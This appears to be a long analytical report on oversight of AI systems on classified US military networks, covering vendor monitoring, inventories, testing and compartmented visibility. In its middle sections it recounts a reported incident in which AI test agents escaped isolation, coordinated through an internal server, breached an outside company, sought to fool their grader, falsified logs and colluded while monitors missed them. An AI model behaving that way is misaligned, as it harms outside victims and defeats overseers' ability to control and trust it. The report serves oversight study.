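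The best evidence that secrecy rules mattered concerns the people who received the alerts. Some of them knew, or may have known, that the list contained unapproved numbers, because they had to judge whether those numbers were suspicious enough to approve. Alexander thought it unlikely that they knew what the agency had told the court. If they had read the agency's reports to the court, one of them might have spotted the mistake. However, the documents don't show whether a rule kept the reports from them or whether nobody thought to send them. It is also unclear whether secrecy rules caused the compliance office to miss the database. The database was poorly documented and sat outside the agency's main system, which could explain the oversight by itself.

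There is better evidence that access wasn't the main obstacle. Five people could have seen both the facts and the false description, and the Justice Department's lawyers got the truth by asking. Alexander also said he had found no sign that anyone had tried to withhold information from overseers. So at least some people largely had permission to combine the information, which is one of the three conditions for visibility. But nobody had the job of comparing the reports with the actual system. The restrictions on access also didn't work very well, since the records and search results reached people who had no authority to use them, often without the rules that should have come with them.

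Secrecy in a broader sense may have mattered more. The court heard only from the government, so no opposing lawyer could ask what "archived" meant or demand to see the list. The public couldn't read the reports, and the engineers who could have corrected errors in them apparently never saw them.

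## Who can see across AI systems on classified networks today?

Many people can see some part of how the US military uses AI on its secret networks, from the analysts who use it to the judges in a lawsuit over one supplier. Nothing public shows that any of them has a whole-system view. That would require records from all the programs, permission to combine them and the ability to recognize what they show. But the government has classified or redacted many of the relevant documents, so someone could have such a view without the public knowing.

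### What the Pentagon has deployed

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put its most advanced models on classified government networks (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that these prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the department's classified networks.

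On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to bring AI to its classified networks. The companies are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Reflection (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the department's label for systems that hold information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive systems. Oracle says its government cloud also supports AI in Top Secret and special access program environments, so even tightly restricted compartments can have AI.

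The usage figures Edwards reports are for GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, which it uses for unclassified work. In its first five months, the platform reached more than 1.3 million users, who wrote tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. These figures measure activity and are little help in working out who is making the decisions. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one official who won't let staff bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another complained that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil. Both would count equally as users, although only the first has changed how a whole team works.

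The department also wants companies to train models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions but didn't learn from them. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data center on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

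This kind of training would make drift in the model's own behavior harder for the company to see. A copy that has learned secrets may reveal them in its answers, so the department would probably restrict both the copy and its test results. The company would learn little about that copy by testing its public model, even every month. Someone with access to the copy would have to keep the fixed test cases and calculate *d*, the share that the copy now answers differently.

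### Finding every copy of one model

The department's break with Anthropic is a rare test of whether its leaders know which AI systems run where. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. By then, other companies had built Claude into their own systems, including the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the data company Palantir operates.

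On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude the week before, and that Claude was embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he made a narrower claim than the department had in October, saying it wasn't using Claude for "war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply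 Chain Risk* (2026) recounts.

The accounts of Maven are hard to reconcile. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have had old information, while Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition. But Claude is a single named product that the secretary had personally ordered removed, so it should be far easier to trace than a gradual change in how people use AI. If the department's leaders had trouble tracing Claude, they would probably have more trouble noticing such a change.

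Michael's estimate that 90% of the work had moved can also be read more hopefully. For him to make it, somebody presumably had at least a rough list of the classified systems that used Claude. A reviewer could start from that list, even if it doesn't record how often people overrule the model.

Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows these tools "are not just plug and play". That fits the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues that AI becomes harder to remove as organizations come to rely on it. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI, so the episode shows something about how hard it is to change suppliers and almost nothing about whether staff could still do the work themselves.

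Changing models also interrupts the measurement of drift. A new model may answer many test cases differently from the first day, so a program that has only its old results can't tell how much of the difference came from the switch and how much came later. The program needs to run the same cases on both models before removing the old one. Michael defends using several suppliers because the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and could have been stuck with one that fell behind. This precaution is sensible, but it spreads the records across more companies.

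### What each observer can see

The table gives the usual position of each observer. Individual programs may allow more or less.

| Observer | What they can usually see | What they probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Their own prompts, the AI's answers and their team's habits | Every other program |
| Program manager | The program's logs, staffing and results | Where work has moved, and whether other programs are changing too |
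| AI vendor | Whatever its contract lets its software and cleared staff monitor | Other vendors' models, and what people do with the answers |
| Pentagon's AI office | Contracts, deployments and activity on platforms it runs | Restricted programs, and the human share of decisions unless programs record it |
| Testing office | How well selected systems perform in tests | Slow changes in daily use after the test |
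| Inspectors general | Records of the programs they audit or investigate | Other departments, and some matters that the secretary may close to them |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Programs that Congress asks it to audit | Some intelligence activities, and problems nobody has asked about |
| Congressional committees | Reports and briefings on programs in their area | Daily records, and programs that belong to other committees |
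| Courts | Evidence in the cases before them | Anything that nobody brings to court |

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office, is probably best placed to look across programs, because it works on department-wide platforms and doesn't have to wait for a complaint. But its job is also to spread AI through the department, so it may see rising use as success and have little reason to ask whether people are still checking the results.

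Inspectors general have broad powers but usually work one case at a time. The secretary of defense can stop the department's inspector general from examining certain operational and intelligence matters, although Congress must be told when this happens. GAO can use cleared staff to compare programs, and it depends less on the department's goodwill because it works for Congress. But it generally needs a request or a legal mandate, and a committee is unlikely to request an audit of a change it hasn't noticed.

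Congress divides its oversight too. The armed services committees cover the military, and the intelligence committees cover the intelligence agencies. For the most sensitive special access programs, the secretary may tell only a few committee leaders. If the satellite program from the earlier example belonged to an intelligence agency, it and the flight program might come before different members of Congress, who might not be free to discuss the programs with each other.

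In 2026, courts closely examined the Pentagon's treatment of one AI supplier, Anthropic, which it had labeled a risk under two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation violated the First Amendment. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The judges had to decide whether the government could blacklist the company, so they had no reason to examine how often an intelligence analyst accepts a model's answer without reading it.

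### How far the vendors can see

A vendor that runs its own model on a classified network might be able to watch every program that uses it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) offers the most detailed published terms. The company provides its models only through the cloud and runs the safety software around them, including classifiers, which sort text into categories and can flag forbidden requests. The company says this setup will let it "independently verify" that the military doesn't use its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. Engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

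According to OpenAI, its staff and monitoring tools do reach classified use. But the published terms don't explain what "in the loop" means, or whether a researcher may see more than one program or compare the logs of several. Under the need-to-know rule, her clearance alone wouldn't entitle her to do either. The agreement also excludes defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a new agreement.

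The monitoring would probably miss a gradual loss of control even if it worked perfectly. Suppose the flight planner asks the model for a schedule and checks it for ten minutes before approving it. A year later, he asks for the same kind of schedule and approves it after three seconds. Both requests are harmless, so the classifier flags neither. OpenAI can't tell the two cases apart unless the software around the model also records the planner's edits and the time he spends.

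The contract language has a similar gap. It bars the AI from taking over high-stakes decisions that law or policy requires a human to approve. A person who approves everything without reading it might well satisfy that clause, even if their share in the decisions is near zero.

Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the contracts through a lawsuit, but many are heavily redacted. They include one document on OpenAI's classified deployment, but by September the government had not produced the equivalents for the other companies. So no published contract establishes whether Google's staff or monitoring tools can see how the military uses its models on classified networks. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that for GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, Google and xAI accepted a clause permitting "all lawful uses" and removed some restrictions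 built into their models. The terms for classified networks could be different.

Outsiders can't check even what OpenAI agreed to, because the company has not released the full contract. Biddle (2026) revealed in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the phrase came from a draft and isn't in the final contract. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, a Pentagon lawyer had at first confirmed the document but later withdrew the confirmation.

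The wording affects visibility because a refusal leaves a record that someone asked for something unusual. If a model refuses less often, its logs will contain fewer of these records unless the software marks the requests in some other way. A program could then escalate its requests without changing its refusal count.

Palantir might have the widest view of any company, although it doesn't make the models. It owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Maven combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools from several companies. Its records could in principle show how officers respond to recommendations from different models, which no single model maker could see. It isn't publicly known whether Maven keeps such records or whether Palantir's employees may study them.

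Toh and Mullins argue that because the military mostly rents its AI, it has limited capacity to oversee the models and the data behind them. Their opinion piece doesn't measure that capacity, but the trouble over Claude gives the argument some support. The vendors may not be able to provide the missing oversight. Each sees only its own product, and a vendor that found a problem might have to criticize a large customer. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own staff. The group would include the right people, but OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue and doesn't mention sharing records.

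### Inventories and testing

Anyone looking for drift across programs would first need to know which programs use AI. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 requires most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement, and the guidance doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system.

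In October 2024, the Biden administration wrote separate rules for national security agencies. Under these rules, each agency was to give the national security advisor a yearly inventory of its "high-impact" AI uses, including those on classified systems. On paper, one official should therefore receive information about secret programs across agencies. It is not publicly clear whether agencies still submit these inventories under President Trump. The inventories would also leave out many routine uses, where people are most likely to stop paying attention. For example, software that drafts supply schedules might not count as high-impact.

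GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, not including classified ones. An internal list may now include those too. But an inventory typically records what a system is for and who runs it, not what share of decisions humans make. That share could fall from 74% to 26% without any change appearing in a complete, accurate list updated every year.

Europe has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. If a system also has civilian uses, the act covers those uses. A European satellite analyst's program would therefore be exempt from the act's registration and monitoring requirements, and any oversight would have to come from her own country's rules.

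The Pentagon's capacity to test AI systems has shrunk as their deployment has grown. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, had 94 staff in early 2025. That May, Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 and said he was removing redundant work. The office may still test the most important systems well, but it has fewer people to retest them a year later, which is necessary to detect drift. The Pentagon policy cited in OpenAI's contract requires rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before deployment. This provides a baseline but no later measurement to compare with it.

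Civilian testing doesn't obviously make up for this. The Commerce Department has a center for AI safety and standards. In November 2026 the Associated Press found that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration had earlier canceled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, according to WSVN's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

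The White House has also worked privately with AI companies on safety measures. In August, Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that this process could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it, but that many details were confidential. Tucker's article for another outlet, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), adds that companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The same month, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, which may have come out of the process Tucker described. It had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the details are secret,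 outsiders can't tell whether any of this involves monitoring how the military uses AI on classified networks.

In a public agreement that followed on September 29, AI companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have internal teams check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and give the results to an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the agreement has no formal enforcement mechanism. The promised controls mostly concern what the models do, such as hacking into systems or helping with weapons. The auditors and board members would also need clearances and access to particular programs to examine classified use. The agreement might help someone catch a dangerous model, but they would probably learn little from it about whether a military team had stopped checking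 a model that was safe.

### When AI helps decide what is secret

*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI in the classification process. Within six months, the department is to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which first make a piece of information secret. Specially designated officials have historically made these decisions.

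According to Feinberg's memo, the present system classifies information incorrectly and traps data in stovepipes. An Air Force notice from August describes frequent overclassification, a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages, and hundreds of officials working with outdated tools. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that these complaints are justified and that automation could help information reach people who need it. He also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary might work out a secret by combining harmless pieces the system had released.

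The pilot could help or hinder a reviewer looking for drift. A single record of classification decisions would let someone with access see whether the department was marking more information secret than a year earlier. At present, that person would have to collect the evidence from hundreds of officials. But the system might also come to influence who can see what. If it slowly began to classify more, people would lose access to documents they didn't know existed, so few would complain. The officials responsible might also approve its suggestions out of habit, which would reduce the human share of classification decisions.

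ACME is at least well suited to measurement. Experienced officials could classify a fixed set of documents now, and the AI could be tested against their decisions each month. Old classifications would make a poorer baseline because so many are wrong, and an AI that disagreed with them might be an improvement. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

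### Could a whole-system view exist in secret?

If someone in government already tracked how AI was changing decisions across classified programs, that work would itself probably be secret. Silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody does it. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that such a view exists or doesn't. Suppose also that if it existed, there would be a 30% chance that a journalist, court or committee would have revealed it by now. After hearing nothing, we should lower the probability only to

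$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.41$$

The 30% is a guess. A higher figure would make the silence more telling, but for a well-kept secret it could easily be lower.

Part of such a view may exist. The department made its agreements centrally, and a handful of companies supply the AI, so many of the records may be in relatively few places. Someone was able to estimate how much classified work had moved away from Claude. Security staff also monitor classified networks for spies and intruders, and they may hold combined logs from several programs. That could meet the first two conditions for visibility.

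Whether anyone would recognize what the records show is the most doubtful part. The logs that security officers use to catch spies record who opened a file and when, but not whether an analyst thought about the AI's answer before accepting it. The figures the department has chosen to publish are counts of users, prompts and agents. In the NSA case, access to the facts didn't help because nobody had the job of comparing them.

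It is quite plausible that a secret office can list the department's AI systems, but it seems much less likely that one has tracked human control across them for several years. Members of Congress could check by asking, in a closed hearing, what share of the AI systems' proposals staff changed this year and how that compares with last year.

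## Is drift in AI harder or easier to see than drift in human organizations?

In most of the cases so far, people did the thinking and other people failed to notice what was going wrong. On balance, drift in an AI model is probably easier to see than drift in a human team, provided that someone keeps records and studies them. Software can record what a model does, and a reviewer can run the same model again on the same input. But copies of one model can change together, which leaves fewer differences to notice, and an AI may write the reports that reviewers rely on. People's growing reliance on the model is no easier to see, because that change happens in the people.

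The best real-world test so far came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems and OpenAI took nine days to realize they had.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach?

On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. It didn't yet know which model was behind the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

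The attackers were OpenAI's agents, copies of a model that each work through a task alone using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws without some of the usual safeguards. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they all fetched software from one internal server, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there.

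METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

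Several people at OpenAI had seen parts of this behavior before the attack:

| Date | Who noticed | What they knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool, then staff on call | Agents in a test were probing the internal network and exchanging messages through the software server | Staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
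| July 5 | Incident responders | The server had crashed, and agents had gained an administrator's control over it | Staff rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI system had broken in | It told the public |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Hugging Face had announced a breach | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI | A test was causing unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Staff investigated but saw no link to Hugging Face |
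| July 20 | Both companies | OpenAI had found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI concluded that its agents' activity was likely related to the breach |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on July 21. Most of the table comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. METR didn't check that report, and METR's investigation didn't cover the company's response to the incident. But the report is embarrassing enough for OpenAI that it probably isn't slanted far in the company's favor. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

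The agents left their messages on OpenAI's own server, and OpenAI stored transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. As far as the report shows, no secrecy rule stopped teams from telling each other what they had seen. Yet on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the staff on call had seen it in June. OpenAI says such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it has promised to define who must respond. As at the NSA, people had access to the facts, but apparently nobody had the job of putting them together.

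The final step required records from two organizations. OpenAI had found some credentials, and Hugging Face knew which ones it had replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard they had already been revoked. Two compartments would have had to establish a need to know before having that conversation, which two companies can have at any time.

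The incident is weak evidence about slow drift in a secret program, though. It built up over days, crashed a server and had a victim outside the company that could detect the break-in and announce it. When a team gradually stops checking its AI, there is no break-in to detect. If agents in one secret program did harm another program, the victim might be able to tell only the few people on its access list. The agents in this case were also taking a test, not doing a department's daily work. So we can't use the incident to estimate how long drift would go unnoticed on classified networks. But it does show that even a company that can read all of its own logs can take about eight weeks to get from first seeing conspicuous misbehavior to drawing the right conclusion about it.

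### Copies that change together

People in an organization usually drift at different speeds. If one team of analysts stops checking its sources, the team next door may still be checking, and anyone who transfers between them will notice the difference. Copies of one model provide less contrast, because a supplier's update may change every program that installs it in the same way. If the satellite analyst and the flight planner from the earlier example were free to compare notes, each would learn that the other's model had also started giving, say, more confident answers, and they might well conclude that this was normal.

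Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. One of its datasets covered 71 models that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another dataset, a leaderboard of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

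This makes it less reassuring that the Pentagon now buys from several suppliers. Suppose a program uses one company's model to check another's answers and alerts a person whenever the two models disagree. On questions like these, when both models are wrong, the program would send no alert about 60% of the time instead of 33%.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each company used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies ranked people independently, the share of applicants whom all of them rejected would be

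$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$$

With the real models, the figure was around 20%. Each company in such a market would see nothing unusual in its own rejections. Someone would have to compare rejections across companies to discover that they had all rejected many of the same people.

These experiments compared different models at one point in time, so they measure shared errors, not shared drift. Copies of a single model should have even more in common, and the OpenAI incident is some evidence of this. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined in, although METR found that they recognized the activity as unethical and outside their task. The agents were reading one another's messages, so their choices weren't independent, and most had come to the board looking for a way to cheat.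 Still, a manager with 533 employees could reasonably hope that one of them would object and warn somebody, and it would be unwise to count on that from hundreds of copies with the same training.

Similarity among copies can also help a reviewer. A fault in one copy is a warning about the rest, as a fault in one RBMK reactor should have been. A pooled test is also best at detecting a shift that goes in the same direction in every copy. So when copies change together, people inside the programs are less likely to notice, but the change is easier to detect for someone who can test one copy properly or pool results from all of them.

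### When AI writes the reports

A senior official can't read every log, so someone has to summarize them, and increasingly an AI will do it. METR had to work this way because its investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

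Those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a misleading description. The first AI reviewer failed to say plainly that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

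METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people couldn't have done the work in six days without AI. The investigators found no specific case of deliberate deception, but they couldn't rule it out, because the model they used for the analysis was one of the two involved in the attack.

People soften bad news too, as the CIA did with its staff's written doubts about Curveball. But different people soften different things. If the same model summarizes the logs of ten programs, it may play down the same kind of problem in all ten, and an official who reads the summaries will find that they agree. Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect when they had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct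 whenever it would have given the same answer. A department that asked a related AI whether its own AI was drifting would therefore learn less than it expected.

An AI that works across compartments could also gain a wider view than any person has. During the OpenAI incident, one agent became a coordinator and directed hundreds of others. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. No one at OpenAI seems to have had a comparable overview at the time.

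There's no public evidence that any AI has a view across compartments on classified networks. Copies of a model don't automatically share what they learn, so software has to connect them through a common memory or server. A department might do this for a sensible reason, such as finding programs that duplicate each other's work. The AI could then hold records that no single employee is allowed to combine. In principle it could report a pattern it found in them, but someone would have to ask the right question and be cleared to hear the answer. The AI would also be reporting on changes in systems like itself.

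### What logs and reruns can show

If the program saved last year's version of a model, its instructions and its settings, a reviewer can run the same 500 images through the old and current versions and calculate *d*, the share of answers that changed. She can't test a human analyst this way, because she can't bring back last year's analyst to look at the same photographs. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and it is often surprisingly frank.

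After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs, using methods it had improved with hindsight. It found that some of the behavior had grown gradually during training. In one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits. When probing helped an agent finish a task, the training process rewarded it, which unintentionally made probing more likely.

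The same search found that during one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A simple count of unauthorized messages would have missed this increase.

This is the part of the incident closest to slow drift. It was in the logs, but OpenAI found it only while looking for the causes of a break-in. The company had monitored models' reasoning mainly in agents that wrote code for its staff, and less in research runs like these. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company expanded the monitoring after learning what to look for, which makes this an easier test.

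Logs can also be incomplete or false. Most of the transcripts that METR examined lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the system had reset. In about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified entries so that the log showed a different command or result from the real one. The falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR's transcripts came from a different log. Employees falsify records too, and in both cases the remedy is to keep a record somewhere that its subject can't access.

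### What an unclassified copy can't show

A researcher without a clearance can't test the model inside a secret program, but she may be able to test an unclassified copy. She could learn about its general tendencies, such as whether it gives in when a user pushes back or exceeds its instructions when a task is hard. If the copies are identical, the results are relevant to every program that uses the model. Researchers can't study an intelligence officer this way, because people can't be copied.

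But the model is only one part of a working system. The satellite program's copy sees images of real launchers and might make mistakes with them that it never makes with commercial photographs. It may also have tools the public copy lacks, such as access to a targeting database, which would give it ways to overstep that the researcher can't test. If the program has trained its copy on secret data, as the Pentagon plans to allow, the two are no longer the same model. Even without such training, the program may have given its copy different standing instructions or let it build up months of notes.

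How often a model oversteps can depend heavily on its setup. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack off-limits systems during the same kind of test. With the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler setup it uses for research models. OpenAI presents this as good news about its products, but it also means that tests of a public copy could greatly underestimate how often the model oversteps in a secret program. Suppose the public copy oversteps in one action out of 10,000. If the program's setup differed as much as OpenAI's two setups did, the rate there could be one in 100. A compartment with 1,000 actions a month would then have about ten incidents a month instead of roughly one a year. OpenAI's experiments were preliminary and covered a single kind of behavior,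 so the factor of 100 might not apply elsewhere, but it's large enough that a reviewer shouldn't assume the two rates are close.

The choice of tasks matters too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model at OpenAI had ever solved. This group supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents given more time to work were also more likely to end up on the board. A researcher who gave the public copy short tasks with known solutions could easily miss the behavior. To choose better tasks, she'd have to guess what makes the secret work difficult, because the people who know can't tell her.

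Above all, a test copy of the AI has no regular users, so even perfect test results can't show whether people in the secret program still check the AI's answers or could do the work without it.

### Why rare patterns need large samples

Some harmful patterns are so rare that one program would hardly ever encounter them. The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, mentioned earlier, estimated how rare they are using 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Rather than read users' chats themselves, the researchers had one AI model screen out clearly irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rate the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

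The most common severe problem was that a conversation could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 out of 1.5 million. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had come to believe something false. The researchers think counts of actual effects like this one are probably minimums, because people who act on bad advice often don't realize it or don't come back to say so.

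At a rate of 0.076%, a compartment with 1,000 conversations a month would average less than one severe case a month, and almost half of all months would have none. If the rate doubled, a reviewer who knew the old rate would need about 35,000 conversations to have a 90% chance of detecting the change, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A single compartment would take about three years to collect that many, while 25 compartments together would take about six weeks.

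Measuring rare patterns also requires very accurate classification. If the rating model had labeled one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, it would have produced about 1,500 false cases, more than the study's total for the most common problem. Sharma and colleagues warn that their classifiers make mistakes and that the rates aren't precise estimates.

The rates also do not carry over easily to other kinds of work. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The study covered only one company's consumer service. An intelligence program has different users who ask different questions, so it would have to measure its own rate.

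Two other limits matter more for gradual loss of control. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for a study of personal well-being, but a military unit might need the old skill if GPS fails. The study also looked at each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so it couldn't show whether anyone came to rely on Claude more over time.

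## Would removing compartments make drift visible?

Large organizations lose track of what they are doing even when nobody is keeping secrets. If that is the usual problem, a government could abolish every compartment and still miss a gradual loss of control over AI, and its secrets would be easier to steal. Three American disasters and a near miss help test this objection, because most of the people involved were free to compare what they knew. Psychologists have also tested part of it directly, by giving groups facts to share and observing how the groups used them.

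### The helicopters nobody expected

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies had closed this airspace to Iraqi aircraft to protect Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS radar plane was controlling both flights. Investigators spent almost two years on the case without finding a single culprit.

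In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, blames "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for a whole operation before it begins. Each unit then adjusts the rules that don't suit its daily work. This usually does no harm, because on most days the units hardly depend on one another. When they suddenly do, each acts as if the others were still following the written rules.

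Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe several procedures that no longer fitted together:

- One AWACS controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to another when they entered the closed zone. Helicopters usually stayed near its edge, so crews had stopped handing them over, probably to save effort. That day the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the controller responsible for it didn't know they were there.
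- The helicopters kept using the radio frequency for flights outside the zone. The operation's commander understood this as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. But the fighters' orders didn't include Black Hawks among the aircraft for which pilots should turn the anti-jamming mode off, so the two groups couldn't have talked even on a shared frequency.
- Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The Army helicopters had an official exception, which nobody had mentioned to the fighter pilots.

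The lead pilot therefore had reason to think that any helicopter he met was hostile, and he mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The Army had shared training photographs with the Air Force, but they were taken from the ground and didn't show the extra fuel tanks these helicopters carried, so they were little use to a pilot flying overhead.

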